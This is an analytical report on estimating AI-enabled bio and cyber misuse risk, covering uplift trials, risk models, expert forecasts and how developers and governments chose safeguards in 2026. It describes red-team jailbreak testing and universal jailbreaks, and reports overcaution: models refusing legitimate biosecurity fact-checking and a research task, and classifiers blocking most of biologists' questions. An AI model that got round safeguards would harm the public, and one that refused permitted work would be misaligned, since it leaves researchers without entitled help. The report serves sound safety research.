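Biosecurity researchers disagree about whom to recruit for these trials. Those who favour novices point out that they outnumber experts. The expected number of successful attackers in a group is its size multiplied by the share who want to attack and by their chance of success. If there are a thousand novices for every expert and both are equally likely to want to cause harm, novices are the greater danger unless an expert is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed.

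Those who favour experts reply that timing matters more. An expert who lacks one skill needs less help than a novice who lacks most of them, and is better at asking questions and recognising bad answers, so a model will probably become dangerous in an expert's hands first. If a company waits until novices succeed in a trial, experts may already be able to use the model to cause harm. Past attackers also included trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had several in its weapons programmes, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

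The evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI is mixed. In RAND's hacking trial, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a similar pattern in a contest, where AI-agent teams had the largest advantage over human-only teams among the lower-ranked teams. Overall, 73% of AI-agent teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of human-only teams. But teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, accuracy rose more among experts (0.88 points out of ten) than among students (0.25 points), although neither gain was statistically significant.

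Anthropic's tests contain evidence for both views. Experts who tried Mythos Preview often said it helped most in the subjects they knew least. One warned that this might be because people can't spot mistakes outside their own field. In the tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

Even if novices gain more from AI, experts may reach a dangerous level first because they start closer to it. An expert whose chance of success rises from 40% to 50% gains less, in relative terms, than a novice whose chance rises from 0.1% to 1%, but is far more likely to succeed. Novice trials are better for estimating how many more people could become capable of an attack, and expert trials are better for early warning. Anthropic's safety policy reflects both concerns, with one threshold for helping people with basic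 technical training make known weapons and another for helping expert-backed teams create new ones.

Expert trials are hard to design and usually small. Experts are scarce and expensive, and they differ from one another far more than novices do. A biologist three years out of a doctorate and a professor with 20 years of experience may both count as experts. In a trial with six people in a group, one unusually good participant can change the result. Experts also vary widely in how they rate models. When three chemical weapons experts rated Mythos 5.1 on a scale of 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

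With around a hundred experts, random assignment would probably balance out most of these differences. A crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar one without it, needs fewer experts. Half of them start with AI. Comparing each expert's two results removes most of the effect of differences in experience. However, the researchers need two equally difficult tasks, and experts who start with AI may use what they learned from it to do better on the second task.

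A crossover trial could also test laboratory work, which Anthropic's expert trials have not covered. Experts can often spot a mistake in a written plan, but diagnosing a failed experiment is a different skill, and AI might help with it more or less than with planning.

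## Risk models and expert forecasts

Uplift trials estimate how much AI improves a person's chance of completing part of an attack. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how many people would try, how long they would keep trying, how much safeguards would slow them down and how much damage a successful attack would do. Risk models combine these quantities into one estimate. Jailbreak tests and uplift trials supply different inputs to it, so neither has to measure risk by itself.

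### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

One of the simplest such models predates today's chatbots. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or from the handful of very powerful actors. In their model, an actor must pass N independent steps between intending an attack and causing a biological event. The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, so the weakest actors nearly always fail and the strongest nearly always succeed. The model assumes that weak actors are far more common than powerful ones.

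If all the steps are equally hard, the calculation for each kind of actor is:

expected successes = number of actors × (chance of passing one step)^N

Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of success at every step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. These invented figures show how much the number of steps matters.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak actors | Expected successes, strong actors |
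|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

When an attack takes five steps, a successful attacker is almost certainly a strong one, even though weak actors outnumber strong ones by a thousand to one. If AI did two of the five steps for everybody, the weak group's expected successes would rise a hundredfold and the strong group's by only about a quarter. Sandberg and Nelson also conclude that powerful actors are the likelier culprits when the chain is long, and that weaker actors quickly become the likelier ones as it gets shorter. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step is the main limit on success.

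The model is too simple to produce a usable risk estimate. It doesn't account for safeguards, and nobody has a good count of the people who intend to carry out a biological attack.

### From jailbreak effort to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model that includes safeguards. In its hypothetical example, a developer's AI assistant could help novices carry out one kind of large-scale attack. The developer wants to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To do so, the developer has to show that releasing the assistant with its safeguards would keep the added risk below an agreed limit.

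The developer first pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole pathway, and each red teamer tries to get useful answers to them. The developer plots the number of requests each person has gotten answered against the time they have spent evading safeguards. Each answer scores between 0 (no help) and 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards).

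Account bans are awkward to test this way because red teamers can't look for jailbreaks once their accounts are closed. The main test leaves accounts open and adds time to the red teamer's total whenever the system would have closed one. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled than the novices it stands in for, so that the estimate is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it. They also want its members to have at least the same information and resources as the novices, earn bonuses for success and hold no shares in the company.

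The red team's results then go into an "uplift model", which uses six quantities:

- a, the number of attempts a year, where an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), how the time t that people will spend on an attempt varies from one person to another
- p(t), the chance of success after time t, estimated separately for no AI and for the assistant without safeguards
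- Q, the number of requests a novice makes per day to the assistant without safeguards
- E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards

Only E(r) comes from the jailbreak test. Capability tests help estimate Q and the chance of success with the unguarded assistant, and specialists have to estimate the rest.

The expected annual harm is the number of attempts, multiplied by the damage per success and by the average chance of success:

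R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant. To find the chance of success with the guarded assistant, the model delays the attacker's progress by the time spent on evasion:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Safeguards increase the time an attacker needs to make r requests, but they don't change the attacker's chance of success after making them.

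In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and anyone who does the necessary work has a 10% chance of success. The work takes 300 days without AI, or 100 days and 200 requests with an AI assistant that has no safeguards. Safeguards add half a day per request, or 100 days in all.

| Situation | Work needed | People who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
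| No assistant | 300 days | 2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 100 days | 30 | 3.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 200 days | 8 | 0.8 |

The unguarded assistant adds 2.8 expected successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.6, so the safeguards remove about 79% of the uplift. If evasion took a full day per request, using the assistant would save no time and the uplift would be zero. Every request could still eventually succeed, so those safeguards would count as a complete failure if measured by attack success rate.

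The same jailbreak test result can also correspond to very different levels of protection. The risk model needs the total effort of getting past the safeguards over the whole pathway, which may be far greater or smaller than the effort of finding one jailbreak. Suppose an attacker needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, the time that the UK institute's testers once reported for biological misuse. If the jailbreak keeps working, finding it adds about one working day to a 100-day project, and the safeguards achieve almost nothing. If the developer closes each jailbreak within a day, the attacker may have to find 100 of them, which would take 700 hours, or almost 90 working days.

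### Keeping the estimate current

The safety case continues after release, because thousands of people may then start looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. Clymer and colleagues set three rules. The developer may release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It must keep the red team working after release, with access to any jailbreaks that a novice could find online or buy. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

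How quickly a developer must respond to a jailbreak depends on the pathway to harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated many deployments in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, risk started to climb but took three months to pass the acceptable limit, because attackers still had a lot of work to do. A developer that responded within a month would therefore keep the risk below that limit.

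That simulation used illustrative inputs, so its three-month figure is not a forecast for any real model. The method also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or a few days. For example, an attacker who wants one convincing fraudulent letter may have it before the developer learns of the jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, it assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts stays the same, though a capable assistant might well lead more people to try. A developer can allow for this by assuming a high number of attempts, but too many cautious assumptions would lead to false alarms and needless restrictions.

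The evidence in the safety case is also uneven. The red team's work is a measurement, but the safety case offers only expert assessment to support the model's other inputs and its main assumptions.

### Nine models of cybercrime

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data for these estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The non-profit organisation SaferAI led the work. Each model estimates annual harm in dollars:

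annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Because the four factors multiply, modest changes add up quickly. If AI raised each of them by 20%, the expected harm would roughly double.

Murray and colleagues break the chance of a successful attack into steps taken from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Each model has at most 14 steps, one for each tactic, and the attacker must succeed at all the steps included. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before. The researchers rejected a full attack tree for a typical network because networks differ too much, data on particular set-ups are scarce, and experts would have had to supply too many estimates.

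Each risk model starts from a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. The researchers estimated this baseline from past incidents, published statistics and a specialist's advice. They then used two benchmarks to estimate how AI would change it. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how each factor in the model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given level. For example, an expert might estimate how many more criminal groups would attempt ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment.

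This takes a lot of expert time. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors and five levels of difficulty for each, so an expert might have to give up to 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a high and a low value, a level of confidence and a reason. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible figures.

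Finally, a computer drew thousands of possible values from the experts' ranges and calculated the annual harm for each combination, producing a spread of possible harms instead of one number.

Estimated harm with late-2025 AI was above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained most of the increase across all nine models. The estimates were higher still for an AI system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

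All of this assumes that attackers have full use of the AI, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because determined attackers could get past most of them at the time, but they explain how to include them, by multiplying by the chance that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since an attacker without access can still attack in the old way:

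annual harm = baseline + (chance of access) × (harm with full access − baseline)

If the baseline is $100 million, full access would raise it to $300 million, and a quarter of attackers get access, the estimate is $150 million. A jailbreak test would help estimate the chance of access, and evidence from the rest of the pathway would supply the two dollar figures. Unlike the uplift model, this formula treats access as all or nothing, so it can't represent an attacker who gets access but loses months doing so.

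Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report from September, lists it as one of two methodological foundations for the field. The other, described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), uses Bayesian networks to set limits on acceptable risk.

### How wide the uncertainty is

For ransomware attacks on small companies, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups agreed fairly well on probabilities, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

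The human experts also disagreed with one another, and they disagreed more as the imagined AI became more capable. A few very high values pulled their average estimate of total harm above the range that contained the middle half of the results. Comparing that average with a risk limit therefore relies heavily on the most pessimistic estimates. Those estimates could be right, since a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the real harm, but nine experts are too few to tell.

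Some results seem to be artifacts of the method. In two of the nine models, those of espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools could hinder an attacker, but they also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average even when their best guess hardly changed.

The link from benchmarks to harm is weak in places too. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase was in phishing, which depends on deception. The simulated experts justified that increase by citing AI's ability to write personalised messages and research its targets, so the benchmark scores probably contributed little to it.

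The benchmark scores also go out of date quickly. The "current" AI in these risk models could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench in October 2025. A month later, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security reports that newer AI models have since beaten that projection. Even if the length doubled only every 4.7 months, it would grow about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. Once AI can solve every task in a benchmark, a risk model tied to it gives the same estimate for all later systems, however capable they are.

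Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the models more useful for setting priorities, such as deciding which steps to defend first or which abilities need better tests.

A narrower model can avoid some of these problems by covering only one bottleneck. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines programs that spread by themselves between computers and destroy data. It considers a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. In a survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters, the median estimated chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under that assumption. Expected annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

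These answers do not depend on a benchmark score, though a developer would still have to decide whether its model had reached the assumed ability. The survey was a small pilot that GovAI ran in 2025, before Claude Mythos appeared. The experts disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would best reduce the risk.

### Forecasting the laboratory trial

These models rely heavily on expert estimates, so it helps to check the estimates against results. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices gave researchers a rare chance to do this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects).

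| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group's median was too high for both conditions, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Much of the virologists' error came from overestimating novices rather than AI, since they expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone. After years of practice, the virologists may have forgotten how hard their skills were to learn. The differences between the groups could be partly due to chance, because the samples were small and none of the comparisons was statistically significant.

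This result is a reason for caution about risk models that rely on specialists, although it comes from only one trial. Modelers might reduce the problem by including good forecasters and testing everyone's estimates on questions that researchers will soon be able to answer.

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely the harm itself was, defining it as a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

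The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI completed the tasks, compared with 5% of those without. They therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly a doubling of the risk. If half the novices with AI succeeded, the median estimate was 1.3%.

It makes sense that the risk would rise more slowly than success in the laboratory, because an attacker has to complete steps that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials in secret, and some outbreaks could result from accidents unrelated to novices or chatbots. Still, small percentages matter for harms this large. If an outbreak killed 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual risk would amount to 400 expected deaths a year.

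The doubling is a judgement about a hypothetical result, not a measured effect of AI, and it came from forecasters most of whom had misjudged the real result. They didn't expect the hypothetical result soon, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Their first forecasts were too high, but these may be too low, especially as the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

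### From test scores to real-world risk

The forecasters had to use judgement to estimate the chance of an outbreak from a test result. Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviews hundreds of papers in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*. The review focuses on what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk.

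Much of the gap between test results and actual harm comes from what the tests leave out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that eight AI developers mostly reported public benchmarks, on which models had quickly reached the top scores. Even the benchmarks meant to capture practical laboratory skill omitted many real-world difficulties, so it was hard to know what a top score implied. Human trials come closer to the harm. In *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner called two of this year's biology trials the most rigorous attempts yet to base such assessments on evidence, but those trials also covered only part of the pathway.

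Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another but that a harder set still does. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real risks. A risk model could use only those tasks, although whether they are relevant is again a judgement.

The uplift model includes the time that safeguards take from attackers but not the time they take from biosecurity researchers. Turner ran into this problem when trying to use AI agents to check the facts in the review. Nearly every AI model refused some of the work because of the subject, and Turner ended up doing it by hand. A developer that used only the uplift model would have no reason to avoid safeguards that block a great deal of legitimate work for a tiny reduction in risk.

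### Inputs few people can check

The most important inputs are often the hardest to verify. In the example of the 100 attempted attacks, ten times as many attempts would raise the guarded assistant's uplift from 0.6 to 6 successes a year, which could make an acceptable release unacceptable. But the safeguards would still remove 79% of the uplift, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out of that percentage. The model is therefore more reliable for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether a risk is below a fixed limit.

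The share of uplift that safeguards remove depends on how persistent attackers are. If 25 people instead of eight would work for 200 days, the same safeguards would remove only 18% of the uplift. Attackers' patience can matter as much as the strength of the safeguards, but nobody can measure it by surveying a representative sample of would-be mass murderers.

A detailed model can hide this kind of ignorance. Adding steps to a model does not make it more accurate if somebody has to guess the figure for each one. When the US National Academies reviewed a large bioterrorism risk assessment that the government had produced in 2006, they found statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, needlessly complicated probability models and far more detail than the data could support. They also questioned how it represented terrorists' behaviour.

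The models also have trouble with dependence between steps or between attackers. Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. But an attacker may use one tactic several times, and the experts had to combine all those uses in their heads. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, although a published jailbreak would help every attacker at once. Such dependence need not change the average harm, but it makes several successes in the same year more likely, which matters if hospitals or emergency services can cope with only one attack at a time.

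The models also exclude some actors. The safety case covers only novices with less than $30,000 because it assumes that the assistant could not raise the risk above the limit by helping anyone else. Sandberg and Nelson's calculation gives a reason to doubt this assumption for long pathways, where the few strong actors may be the most likely to succeed.

Murray and colleagues model strong attackers but not defenders who adapt to AI. Their method also works poorly for attacks that nobody has yet attempted. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of uplift still gives zero.

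### Deciding without a model

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a decision made without a model rests on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. A developer that releases an assistant because jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time has implicitly made assumptions about how many people will try, how long they will persist and what else they could use. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

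That is a good argument for building a model, but a weaker one for acting on its final number. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method, suggests that experts might give better estimates if researchers simply described everything a new AI system can do and asked how much harm it would likely cause each year. The experts could then use evidence that a benchmark score leaves out. The commenter doubts, for instance, that such scores are much use for estimating the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview.

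This may well be true of the total. But a developer could not use a direct estimate to decide whether to spend its next month on faster patching, stricter identity checks or better refusals, whereas it could compare these options using the uplift model. Researchers could also collect both kinds of estimate from the same experts. If an expert's direct estimate were ten times the figure calculated from their step-by-step answers, either the model omits a route to harm or the expert would have to reconsider one of the estimates.

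## How the choice of measure has moved safeguards

In 2026, several companies and governments had to choose between safeguards, and some explained which test results they had relied on. Their explanations are useful evidence of whether the choice of measure affects where safeguards are applied. But a company that cites a test may also have commercial or political reasons for its choice, and a government may give no reason at all.

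### From restricted access to general release

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, through the Project Glasswing programme. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the next two models, explains that models of this class were capable enough to pose significant risks. The company had hoped to release them widely once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

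On 9 June, Anthropic decided that its safeguards were strong enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Most of its evidence was about jailbreaks. Outsiders competing for rewards had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But AISI had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

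By Anthropic's account, the company restricted the model because of its abilities and released it because of its resistance to jailbreaks. Project Glasswing's members received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards.

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. They check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects either, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice.

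This routing makes a refusal rate hard to interpret. If Opus 4.8 gives a helpful answer, a test may record no refusal, although the attacker has gained nothing that Opus 4.8 couldn't already provide. Brown and colleagues' proposed uplift measure is more informative because it compares a strong guarded model with a weaker one. Suppose Opus 4.8 can complete 40% of a set of malicious tasks and an unguarded Fable 5 can complete 70%. If the classifiers catch 90% of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, and route them to Opus 4.8, the attacker completes 43%. Routing has cut the uplift from 30 percentage points to three, but the attacker can still get any help that Opus 4.8 gives.

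Anthropic chose what the classifiers cover partly by thinking about whole attacks. The model could study a target and move through its network as well as exploit software flaws, so the cyber classifiers cover offensive work in general. In biology, Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It extended the safeguard to most biology and chemistry requests because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. It cited a gene therapy task on which Mythos-class models outperformed specialised biology models. This test of legitimate research ability helped justify a much broader safeguard, which a low jailbreak rate on weapons questions would not have done.

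Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The company says this policy harms its relations with customers.

### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic reports that, on average, fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards. Attackers are probably a tiny share of users. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and 4% of sessions trigger a classifier, then 40,000 of every million sessions trigger one, and at most 100 of those are malicious. More than 99% of the sessions affected would therefore come from legitimate users.

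Routing disrupts these users' work less than a refusal would, since they still get an answer from a capable model. But it affects some professions more than others. At launch, a biologist would have lost access to Fable 5 for most professional questions, while a lawyer might never have noticed the safeguards. Anthropic accepted this in order to release the model early, and told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards might at first block some harmless requests and that it was working to improve them.

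Customers' complaints then put pressure on Anthropic to intervene less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that developers had strongly criticised the interventions. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. In September, Anthropic announced 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

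Anthropic described these changes as improvements. The classifiers may have become more accurate, or the company may have let more borderline requests through, and a count of interventions can't distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, testers would also need to know how many harmful requests the classifiers missed before and after the change.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government issued the order because it had learned of a jailbreak, but the letter did not give that reason.

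Anthropic replied with an argument about uplift. It had reviewed a demonstration where the jailbreak revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could identify the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also argued that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases.

If Anthropic was right about the government's reason, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same jailbreak because the government treated its existence as evidence of danger, while Anthropic asked how much it added to what an attacker could already do.

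Anthropic's question is better suited to estimating harm, but its answer was not conclusive. One person's demonstration on minor flaws doesn't show the most that a skilled attacker could do with the jailbreak. Anthropic was also judging its own product and had a large commercial interest in the result. But the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the danger justified withdrawing the model.

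The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that it had added safeguards. When access returned the next day, some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, also fell back to Opus 4.8, according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). The timing suggests that these extra fallbacks were a condition of the model's return, but this is an inference. If so, concern about a jailbreak led to tighter model-level safeguards that also affected ordinary programmers.

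### What open weights change

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these options, including routing, account monitoring and withdrawal. A jailbreak rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger of an open-weight model. The model's capabilities after someone has removed its safeguards matter more.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, responded to this problem by trying to limit the ability itself. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro was due to become open-weight in November. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot removed material related to cybersecurity from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version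 trained without these measures.

Filtering lowered the model's score from 90.5% to 81%, which roughly doubled its failure rate. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model scored only 33%. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the 57.5-point rise that would have occurred without it. An attacker who switched to the new model would still gain a great deal.

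Moonshot tested the model's hacking ability, reduced it and reported both scores, so the measure and the safeguard are closely connected in this case. The company said it did not want to publish open weights that would extend the absolute limit of cyber capabilities. If that limit includes closed models, an open-weight model could meet this standard and still be more dangerous than anything attackers could previously download. Chinese officials had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology a week earlier, which may have influenced Moonshot, though its stated concern was misuse.

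Moonshot also argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. Removing cyber material may make the model less useful for this work, since finding a flaw is often the first step in repairing it.

The 81% score also does not measure how well the model would perform after retraining. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) examined a similar safeguard in models that work with proteins. Filtering reduced the targeted ability while leaving others largely intact, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training. Filtering the data used in a model's initial training is often much harder to undo than refusal training, which is why AISI considers it one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models.

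Moonshot's version may be weaker than that. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the base may still contain much of what Moonshot filtered out of the later stages.

### Testing a supposed chokepoint

Developers of specialised biology tools sometimes publish a paper about a tool but keep the program private, to protect their business or to limit misuse. Keeping the program private limits misuse only if attackers can't get the same abilities another way. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people get around such limits by modifying biology tools or building their own.

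In October, researchers from AISI and SecureBio published a test of this possibility, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave coding agents training data, limited computing time and a published description of a biology tool, then compared the tool each agent built with the original. The agents reproduced selected functions of the two simpler tools for tens of dollars per attempt, but none clearly reproduced the most complex of the three.

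The result is a reason not to treat a private program as a chokepoint, but it does not show that agents can rebuild dangerous tools. Two of the three tools were already public, and the third was private for commercial reasons. The agents may have remembered parts of the public programs from their training. Each score also covered only one function, and some high scores on the most complex tool came from copying known answers instead of building a working tool.

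In the experiment, giving agents the full paper rather than a short summary helped modestly with one tool and made no consistent difference with the others, so publishing less detail may achieve little. Restricting access to data might work better, because data could be harder for an agent to replace, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more research on this. Every agent in the experiment received the training data, so testing that restriction would require another experiment in which agents had to work without it.

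The researchers also tried to include Claude Fable 5, but its safeguards led it to refuse the task. Other models completed much of it. A test of Fable 5 alone would have made refusal look like a much stronger barrier than it was.

### Protection outside the model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations that might be attacked. On 1 December, the day AISI announced that two models had solved its Zero Energy range, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It told organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to repair flaws in the remaining ones within hours rather than days. It also told them to watch continuously for intruders and to remove old systems that they can't repair or monitor.

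KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. A hospital or bank must therefore prepare for attackers whom OpenAI's safeguards will not stop. These organisations could not have worked out from a jailbreak rate how strong their own defences needed to be.

The NCSC linked its advice directly to AISI's results but acknowledged that none of the advice was new. The NCSC had already called for urgent investment in resilience in *Cyber chief*, a November news release. The test therefore seems to have affected the urgency of the advice more than its content. For example, the NCSC now considers most cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier out of date.

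The agency thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially poorly protected ones, but said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Real attacks had also changed more slowly than the test results. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued fixes at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Faster fixes may have prevented some attacks, or attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

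Restricting the most capable models can give defenders time to make these changes. A commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI argues that Mythos-level ability will probably spread and that no one can contain it within a single model. On that view, Project Glasswing's main benefit was to give defenders a head start, and its success depends on how many flaws its members repaired before attackers had similar models.

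Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests before filling them, which could stop an attacker whichever AI model had helped, including an open-weight one. But screening is a chokepoint only if every practical route to the material passes through a supplier that screens effectively, so screening also needs testing. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools that their makers had recently strengthened against AI-assisted design, and further upgrades improved the results.

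The following table compares how these safeguards hold up against an attacker who uses an open-weight model.

| Safeguard | Does it work against an open-weight model? | What a useful test would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, classifiers and routing | Not once users remove them | Effort needed to evade them, and legitimate requests affected |
| Account monitoring | No | Share of attackers caught, and how quickly |
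| Access for vetted users only | No, once a comparable open-weight model exists | How long defenders' head start lasts |
| Removing training material | Yes, unless retraining restores the ability | Ability after retraining |
| Faster repairs and network monitoring | Yes | Success of simulated attacks against active defenders |
| Screening DNA orders | Yes | Share of dangerous orders caught, and legitimate orders delayed |

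### How frameworks define their thresholds

Most large AI developers have published frameworks that specify when a model needs stronger safeguards. Under these frameworks, developers judge whether a model is dangerous mainly by its capability or uplift, and treat resistance to jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

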